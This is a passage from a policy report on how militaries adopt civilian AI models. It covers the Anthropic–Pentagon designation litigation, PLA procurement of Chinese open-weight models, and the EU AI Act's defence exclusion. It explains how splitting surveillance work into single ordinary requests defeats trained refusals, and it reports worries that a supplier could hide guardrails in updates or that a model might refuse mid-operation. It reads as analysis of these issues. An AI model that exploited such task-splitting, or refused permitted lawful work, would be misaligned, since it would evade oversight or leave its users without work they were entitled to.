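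The Act normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency head may delay both for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic argued that there was no real urgency. Katsas held that any error in delaying notice and response was harmless, because the company had since put its case to Hegseth and lost. On less intrusive measures, he accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor.

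#### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the two statutes' different definitions. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of § 3252. A court can consistently hold that Anthropic is not an adversary under § 3252 but is covered by "any person" in the other statute.

The definitions cannot explain the disagreement over free speech. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which he relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon excluded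 the company only when it finally refused the contract term.

That is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but it explains less about why the response was so broad. A customer that dislikes a contract term can stop buying, but Trump and Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from the unrelated business of defence contractors. Lin judged all these actions together, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The refusal could have set off the dispute, and the public criticism could have made the punishment worse.

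On 2 March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not last. They were right about § 3252, but the exclusion under the 2018 Act has so far remained in force.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented only because she concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her position, reporting that she argued Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

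Henderson first looked at the words listed with "manipulate", which is the last item in a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read it as covering the same kind of conduct, "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also drew on the Act's legislative history and concluded that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out this reasoning with page references to the opinion. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in court.

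The Act's wording helps Katsas but does not settle the matter. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and "extract data" requires no malice. But Henderson's argument about consequences is stronger. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating a product. Most commercial software comes with some limits on use. If enforcing them counts as manipulation, the Act covers a very large number of ordinary suppliers, who must rely mainly on the Secretary's restraint for protection.

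Henderson also thought that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. She did not think Congress had meant the Act to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

None of this was surprising after the hearing in May. There, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, and said she saw no evidence of malice. Her colleagues were more worried about the technology. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

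### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier thinks the legislative history contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions.

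The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling in California also help Anthropic's chances.

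It is unclear whether the government appealed the California judgment. Reporters expected it to, and it would normally have had until 26 October. An earlier appeal has been before the Ninth Circuit, the court above Lin's, since April, but it concerns the temporary order she issued in March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its D.C. Circuit brief.

For now, the exclusion under the 2018 Act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including products that contractors build for them. At a hearing on 30 July, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Lin that most civilian agencies had continued to work with the company and that two had paused their contracts (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

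### What the other suppliers kept

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's term but says it still has red lines, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. On paper, this position resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI plans to enforce it differently. It says it hosts the models itself and relies on its own filters and staff as well as on the contract.

The contract sets its own limit on surveillance. In March 2026 OpenAI published amended wording that forbids the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. For example, the contract would forbid the Pentagon to use OpenAI's model to track Americans with location data it had bought, even if the purchase was lawful. The Pentagon had refused to accept a similar restriction from Anthropic. The wording leaves harder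 cases unresolved, such as a search for foreign agents that also picks up Americans unintentionally, and outsiders cannot check how OpenAI and the Pentagon would resolve them.

Less is publicly known about Google. Axios has reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If so, it kept less control than OpenAI says it did. Even fewer limits on xAI's models are known. xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard, and its models are now used in Maven. The government has not released either company's agreement for classified networks, so the agreements may contain unreported restrictions.

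Some of the people who build these models would have preferred Anthropic's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic was in court because it had refused a standard that OpenAI and Google had accepted.

The majority's reading of the 2018 Act fits OpenAI at least as well as Anthropic. OpenAI can tighten a model's filter while military staff are using it, which Anthropic could never do on a sealed network. OpenAI would then be skilfully controlling a product and declining to allow some uses of it, which fits the dictionary definitions Katsas used. OpenAI is safe from designation because the Pentagon is content with their contract, but the Pentagon could change its mind. NSPM-11's rule against supplier interference gives the Pentagon another ground for objecting.

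### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic could not see or control what happened to Claude on the Pentagon's sealed networks, so any technical limit on its use had to be built into its weights before delivery.

Developers can train some limits into a model. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

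Training a model to refuse works tolerably well against requests for weapons recipes because the request usually reveals its purpose. The two uses in dispute are much harder to detect. Whether a strike is autonomous depends on whether a person reviews the model's output before the weapon fires, and the model often has no information about that. An instruction to rank forty vehicles by threat is the same whether or not an officer will review the ranking.

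It is similarly hard to train a model to refuse mass surveillance, because mass surveillance is a matter of scale. A model does the same work when it summarises one suspect's phone and travel records under a warrant as when it summarises one of ten million such files in a sweep. If the software around the model supplies the files one at a time, each request looks ordinary. A supplier could train the model to refuse all such work, but that would make it useless for much legitimate intelligence analysis.

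For these two uses, a contract is the most natural way to set a limit, but the limit works only if somebody can see how the customer uses the model. On a sealed network, the supplier has to rely on the customer's honesty or a leak to find out.

The supplier's remaining power is over the next version. Models go out of date within months, and a supplier can refuse to provide a successor or can train it differently. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, stressed this at the July hearing. He argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but cannot "peek beneath the hood" of a frontier model, and that the supplier could slip a new guardrail into each update. Lin asked whether a shipment of drones with a hidden software component would be so different. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than traditional software.

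A model that stops working halfway through an operation could get people killed, and a military would be foolish to ignore that possibility. The D.C. Circuit's majority called it a "deeply sobering prospect". Every supplier's models carry this risk. OpenAI, Google and xAI train their models too, and the Pentagon cannot see inside those either. A signed promise to allow all lawful uses does not prevent a model from refusing a lawful request, because refusals come from training, and training is imprecise. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for instance, came from Claude's ordinary commercial version. Removing Anthropic therefore removed one company's future guardrails but did not solve the general problem. The Pentagon would reduce the risk more by testing each new version rigorously before installing it, whoever the supplier is.

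### Should elected governments set the terms?

The case for the Pentagon is mainly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove a private company's chief executive over its usage policy. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, a headquarters that ran five models would have to follow five sets of private rules as well as the laws of war. Officers would have to remember, under pressure, what each model may be used for. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor selling the military something essential while reserving control over its lawful uses.

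Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a statement on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The argument shows that a government need not buy a product on terms it dislikes, which Lin accepted and hardly anybody disputes. The argument does not show that a company must sell without conditions, or that the government may punish one that refuses. Hegseth's word "veto" also overstates Anthropic's power, because the company's ban covered only its own model and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

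The complaint had some truth at the time, though. Michael has admitted that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. When a military has only one suitable model, the supplier's conditions constrain what the military can do, at least until it finds another. The democratic argument was therefore strongest in February 2026 and has weakened with each new supplier the Pentagon has signed.

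The other difficulty is that the executive branch decides from day to day what it considers "lawful", and in intelligence work it often decides in secret. If Amodei is right that surveillance law did not anticipate AI, a use could be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it. The democratic remedy is for Congress to write the limit into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until it does, a company that declines to take part is turning down a job it dislikes, as contractors ordinarily may, and is not overriding anyone's vote.

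Contractors complicate matters because the Pentagon can stop buying Claude directly and still find it inside products from a dozen other firms. It needs some power to exclude a component, and asking every firm about every use would be slow. This is the best practical argument for the D.C. Circuit's result. The argument justifies a rule that keeps Claude out of particular defence systems. Hegseth's original order went well beyond that, because it would have cut contractors off from Anthropic altogether. Harlow told Lin that Hegseth had no legal authority for anything so broad.

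### Do suppliers know best where their models fail?

Anthropic presented its proposals as technical advice. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposals came from the company's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

This argument is fairly persuasive for autonomous weapons, because the developer has trained the model, tested it at length and watched millions of people use it. If the manufacturer of a helicopter engine warned that it fails in heavy dust, a sensible air force would not treat the warning as disloyalty. But the developer does not know the sensors, the enemy, the rules of engagement or the software that an integrator has built around the model, and on a sealed network it never finds out how the model performed. A developer working from general tests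 therefore cannot judge well which military uses the model is reliable enough for. Claude, for example, might be too unreliable to select targets in a city but good enough to intercept incoming missiles at sea, where the military already has long experience with automatic systems.

If a supplier limits a military use because its model is unreliable, the limit should change as the model's reliability does. The natural approach would be to agree on a test and end the ban once the model makes fewer than a set number of errors under set conditions. The supplier and the armed forces would measure the errors together, drawing on what each of them knows. A flat contractual ban is cruder, but it is a reasonable stopgap until such a test exists.

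The reliability argument gives little support to the surveillance ban. Claude might collect more data than its user wanted, but better training could fix that. Anthropic also opposes domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance more effective. This objection is a moral and political judgement about what the company is willing to help build. Anthropic has no special technical knowledge to offer here, and has the same standing to make the judgement as any other firm or citizen. The judgement is enough to justify declining the work, but it is not a reason for the Pentagon to defer to the company.

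If the Pentagon cannot look inside a model, as the government says, it depends on the developer to tell it where the model fails. That is the best reason to want suppliers to speak up. Mongan pointed out to Lin that a real saboteur would not take a public stand over contract terms, but would "promise anything" and then do the damage. Anthropic announced its limits, argued for them and lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, so another developer with private doubts about its model now has a good commercial reason to sign and keep quiet.

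## How does China bring civilian models into its armed forces?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use some of the country's best civilian models without asking the companies that made them. Most Chinese AI labs publish their models' weights, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. China therefore has no known counterpart to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use. The PLA deals mostly with integrators that adapt published models.

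Outsiders know about these deals mainly from purchasing notices that the PLA publishes. The notices are unclassified, so they cover only the less secret purchases.

### How military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is China's state strategy of drawing civilian technology, firms and research into its armed forces. An older policy, begun under Deng Xiaoping in 1978, worked largely in the other direction by encouraging military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence policy. Xi wants the People's Liberation Army to draw on civilian technology, and wants civilian firms to compete with the state-owned defence groups that have long dominated the market. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security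 and Emerging Technology, traces this history and notes that Beijing now uses the term less in public, although its goals have not changed.

In 2017 the Communist Party's leadership created a commission, headed by Xi, to run the strategy. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and whose departments oversee the PLA's purchases. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities that work closely with the armed forces.

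Companies have financial reasons to take part. Beijing offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt civilian products for military use, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of an article by CSET researchers. A firm usually starts on the PLA's online procurement platform, where a military unit posts a request, companies bid, and the unit publishes a notice naming the winner. The first contract may be tiny, but a firm that does it well can be invited to bid for unadvertised contracts, where margins are often better than in the civilian market.

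The state also supports the model developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so they had an incentive to stress these ties.

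University laboratories do applied work as well as basic research. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, runs a national research centre for drones and won 33 AI-related PLA contracts in two years. One contract, worth almost $700,000, was to design and verify an algorithm. Civilian universities take part too. Tsinghua, for example, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which could help the PLA test how easily an adversary can fool a drone's targeting system.

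Chinese law also allows the state to demand help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. Lawyers disagree about how far the intelligence law reaches, and it does not cover military purchasing in general. Beijing is not publicly known to have used either law to make an AI developer adapt a model for the PLA. It would seldom need to, because the weights are free and many firms want the work.

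### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more.

Of these 338, 243 are companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, just under half of the group's total and more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. But their contracts averaged only $170,048, against $747,340 for state-owned enterprises, so they received 26% of the disclosed money while state-owned enterprises received 63%. The often-quoted finding that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers are private is a share of organisations, not of contracts or money. It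 also leaves out the large majority of suppliers, which won only a single contract and which the study did not classify.

Some of these firms are also less independent of the state than the word "private" suggests. The researchers relied on companies' published ownership information, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. Its former parent, iFlytek, helped build the surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, has a founder from a state aircraft design institute and received large investments from two regional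 governments.

The dataset is weaker evidence about foundation models than the headline numbers suggest, because it includes contracts supporting any AI-enabled or autonomous technology, such as drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, which is small compared with China's annual military spending of several hundred billion dollars.

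Demand grew. The PLA published 1,039 such notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but its counts give 20%. State-owned enterprises won 63% of the contracts they bid for, and nontraditional vendors won 61%. These similar rates suggest fair competition, but they leave out many losing bidders because each notice names only the three most competitive.

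### What the PLA asks for

Award notices contain little information about the product, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the requests that come earlier in the process. It covers more than 9,000 of them from the same two years.

Many of the requests are for decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest options to a commander. One was for a system in which several "large foundation models" would process video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests are for finding, identifying and tracking targets, especially ships and submarines, and a few are for assessing damage after a strike.

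The PLA also wants AI for psychological warfare. It requested a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse people as targets for influence. One unit asked for a deepfake system with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so some of this technology is meant for people inside China.

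None of the requests is for a major weapon. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which the researchers take as a sign that the military is experimenting. These limits also favour civilian models, because a small vendor with three months and a few hundred thousand dollars cannot train a competitive foundation model and will adapt an existing one. The vendor then has little time to test whether the adapted model is reliable.

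The researchers did not count requests by technique or task, because many were too vague to classify. They also left out references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers have to write to the researchers to check a quotation.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick announced a forthcoming study specifically on language models and previewed some of its findings, including requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. The study was not on CSET's list of new reports in early October.

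### Tenders that name a model

DeepSeek, a company whose cheap and capable open-weight models became famous in early 2025, appears in PLA tenders more often than its rivals. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned its rival Qwen (carried by the Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) described "dozens" of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which carries around 25,000 a day.

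Later notices name a wider range of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several that the two House committees found. Together with the CSET preview, they give a fair idea of what military units want from civilian models:

| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, to be adapted for local use | IANS |
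| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where staff practise attacks and defence on computer systems | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
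| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Models to write software and build agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

The committees also cite a 10 July notice for a cyber range. Its wording is nearly the same as that of the March 2025 notice, so the two may belong to one project.

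Much of this is office work, and a military hospital needs the same help with its records as a civilian one. The May 2026 notice matters more for control, because on a network without internet access the four developers would see no more of how their models are used than Anthropic could with Claude Gov, although Anthropic at least knew who had its model.

Private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown found. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company from China's coal belt that is cleared for classified projects and runs its products on Huawei chips. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun, recounts the case and sensibly concludes that the number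 of contracts is a poor measure of capability. (Sun writes that Jamestown looked at hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, but Jamestown itself says dozens.) Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch* (2025) notes that the PLA also barred four universities from procurement in late 2025.

### DataExa, Tianji and MilClaw

DataExa, a private company in Xiamen founded by Hong Wanfu in 2014, sells software to China's central bank and China Mobile, and also sells to the PLA. In 2023 it launched Tianji, a language model for military work. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, which draws mostly on the company's own material, describes Tianji as answering military questions, planning missions, allocating forces, optimising operations and compiling intelligence. One of DataExa's sample questions is which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington carries.

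Tianji comes in sizes of 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). The largest version seems to need six Huawei chips to run locally. Customers can also connect DeepSeek. *China: Technosphere* does not name a base model for Tianji, so DataExa may have built its own or adapted another developer's. Alibaba released Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters in 2023, and the matching sizes suggest, but do not prove, that Tianji is based on Qwen.

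According to the company, a PLA theatre command uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport, and a joint operations centre used it to cut the sequence from threat assessment through target allocation to damage assessment to eight seconds. No real strike could fit into that time, because the weapon has to reach the target before anyone can assess the damage, so the figure must describe a simulation or the computing time alone. It also doesn't measure whether the model chose the right targets.

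DataExa's customer list includes the army, navy, air force, Rocket Force and several military academies, but it doesn't show which of them bought Tianji. It also includes the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved in April 2024. Firmer evidence comes from a procurement document, which shows that DataExa supplied a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defense Technology, which is based there.

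In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, which carries out tasks on its user's computer. No buyer is publicly known. If the PLA adopts it, the errors to worry about will be different, because an agent can act on a mistake before an officer has read it.

### From a contract to a working system

These documents are good evidence that the PLA wants civilian models and pays firms to adapt them, but much weaker evidence that the adapted models work or that troops use them. The House committees, for instance, did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but based this on a contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek-based model.

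Published performance figures are weak evidence of how well these systems work. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and they estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. These times don't show whether the system's assessments were correct. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that training DeepSeek used about 40% less energy than training "GPT-4-class" systems with the same accuracy, but OpenAI never published the GPT-4 training figures needed for that comparison.

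It is also unclear from the notices whether the original developers agreed. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. Zhipu may be closer to the PLA. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees expressed "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between Zhipu and the PLA, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A company would not need such visits just to publish its weights, but they could have been about something as ordinary as a support contract.

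Chinese military researchers have trained domestic systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). This technique, called distillation, transfers some of a model's abilities to another model without copying its weights. Neither company offers its models in China or has agreed to this use. Beijing rejects American accusations that Chinese AI companies have distilled US models.

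### Which rules apply to the adapted model

China regulates civilian generative AI fairly strictly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to control what their models generate, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. But the Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a model on a closed military network.

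The Cybersecurity Law also leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. If the Commission has issued rules on how to test a language model before a unit uses it, they do not appear to be public. The American rules on this are partly secret, but NSPM-11 publicly requires agencies to test their systems.

Civilian rules may still affect military models indirectly. If a developer trains its model to avoid politically sensitive answers, the published weights contain that behaviour, and the PLA gets it with the model. This might hinder an intelligence analyst who needs a frank summary of Taiwanese politics. An integrator would then have a reason to train the behaviour away, just as Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less.

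In papers that the Jamestown Foundation reviewed, PLA writers warn that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations from defence institutes report that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the samples were too small for statistical confidence. Jamestown contrasts V3 with R1, which it describes as much larger, but the two are the same size because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model. Someone has confused the versions, so it is unclear which model the warning concerns.

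Some of the same literature proposes safeguards, including multifactor authentication and watermarks to trace a model's origin. These would help keep spies and thieves out, but an authorised officer could still receive a bad list of targets.

Officially, the PLA relies on its commanders to have the final say over AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper for statements of this principle. The number of articles containing one rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, slightly faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. Lim did not read every article closely. Because nothing appears in the newspaper without approval, he treats the counts as evidence of the institution's official position, not of what officers believe or do.

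This position relies on officers to catch the mistakes of decision-support systems, but Probasco and her co-authors report that the PLA values these systems partly because they could compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Xi's purges have made this problem worse. By January 2026, five of the six men he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience.

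Beijing says similar things abroad. In a 2021 position paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons, it called for weapons to remain under human control, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China did not endorse the non-binding blueprint on military AI from a summit in Seoul in September 2024. None of these statements sets a standard for a language model that ranks targets and leaves the decision to an officer.

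### Central direction or ordinary contracting?

The central government's involvement can make this transfer look like a single plan. Xi has told the PLA to adopt AI faster and heads the commission set up to bring civilian technology into it. He met DeepSeek's founder at a symposium in February 2025. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so the free supply of model weights is also partly government policy.

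The purchasing records look much more like an ordinary market. Thousands of organisations bid, most contracts are small, and some bidders cheat. A unit that asks for "DeepSeek or Qwen" has apparently not been told which company to favour. Labs also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. American companies such as Airbnb now run customised Qwen models.

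However, the records would look the same even if Beijing closely directed the most important projects. CSET's researchers think the PLA publishes such detailed requests to reach firms outside the traditional defence industry. A secret arrangement between the Central Military Commission and a leading lab would not appear on the platform, so the public evidence is biased towards the commercial reading. CSET's researchers also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the trends they found.

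China most plausibly combines state direction with competition between firms. Beijing decides that the PLA should adopt AI quickly, pays for part of the infrastructure and pushes buyers towards Chinese hardware, then lets firms compete to do the work. Sun adds that US chip controls have made private firms more dependent on state-favoured suppliers such as Huawei, which gives them more reason to prove their loyalty by taking military contracts. A firm can respond to that incentive without receiving an order. The Pentagon also sets priorities from the top and buys prototypes from competing companies, but the two countries differ more in what happens to a company that refuses military work.

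### Could a Chinese developer refuse?

An integrator such as 100 Trust can refuse simply by not bidding. With thousands of other bidders, the PLA would hardly notice.

A developer that has published its weights has very little left to withhold beyond newer models, hosted services and its engineers' help with fine-tuning. If it withheld those, it would be refusing a state that may own some of its shares and subsidise its computing power, and that can invoke the intelligence law if the work counts as intelligence. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have refused the PLA. The PLA may never have asked, the labs may have been happy to help, or a lab may have refused without disclosing it.

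Anthropic lost its defence work when it refused, and Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. But it could sue the government, and has so far won one of its two cases. Neither court ordered it to supply anything. A Chinese company has no comparable chance of beating the armed forces in court.

The practical difference is smaller for the armed forces. The Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months, and the PLA can download a substitute for any open-weight model in an afternoon. This could change if Chinese labs stop publishing their strongest models and keep them on their own servers, because the PLA would then have to request access. According to the House committees, some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

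## How do European states bring civilian models into defence?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI in all 27 member states but does not apply to systems that companies sell or governments use purely for defence. China has a similar exclusion, as its rules on civilian AI do not cover the closed networks of its armed forces. European armed forces instead work under national directives, contracts and the laws of war. While the Pentagon's main dispute has been with a supplier that restricts military use, the more prominent concern in Europe, especially in France, is that so many of the suppliers are American.

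### The defence exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators settled this wording late in their talks, according to Verfassungsblog, an academic blog on constitutional law. Recital 24 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters thought public international law was a better framework for military AI.

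The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who makes it. If a company sells hospitals a scheduling system built on a foundation model, the Act applies to that system. If an army buys the same system to schedule convoys, the army's use falls outside the Act, but the company must still meet all the Act's requirements for its hospital customers. If the company markets one product to both hospitals and armies, the product is in scope because its purpose is not exclusively military, although the Act does not restrict how the army uses it. If the army hands a military surveillance system to the border police, the system comes into scope and the police must make sure it complies.

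The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a web page for the general public, describes the systems exempt from the AI Act as those "exclusively designed" for military purposes. The Act's exemption is broader and also covers an army's military use of an ordinary civilian product. Much of the transfer of civilian models into defence happens this way.

National security and public security are hard to separate when soldiers do police work. French troops have patrolled railway stations against terrorism since 2015. If they used software to detect suspicious behaviour in camera footage, France could classify this as national security, which the EU AI Act excludes, or as public security, which it covers. A Verfassungsblog post predicts that this distinction will cause legal uncertainty and says a future court ruling might narrow the exclusion. The EU's Court of Justice has already held,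 in cases about telephone and internet data, that a government cannot avoid EU law just by invoking national security.

### What still binds the civilian version

The exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished products. The Act deals separately with the foundation model inside a product, which it calls a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

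A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has four main duties under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's official text as of July 2026. It must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on the scale of a whole society. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks.

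A developer that sells to both banks and an army must meet all these obligations for the version it sells to banks. The army benefits indirectly, because its integrator can start from documentation that a regulator may ask to see. Someone building a targeting system may have no legal right to this information, since the duty to provide it exists partly to help builders comply with an Act that doesn't apply to such systems. A defence ministry can still require the same documents in its contract.

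The model's documentation describes the civilian version, so if the supplier trains the model further on military reports and teaches it to refuse less, the old test results no longer describe what the army is using. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers a general-purpose model made only for a defence ministry, because the military exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. A government would probably answer any regulator's request by citing member states' control of national security, which the Act also protects.

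### When does a modifier become the provider?

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. Anyone who substantially alters the model can become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission considers whether the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

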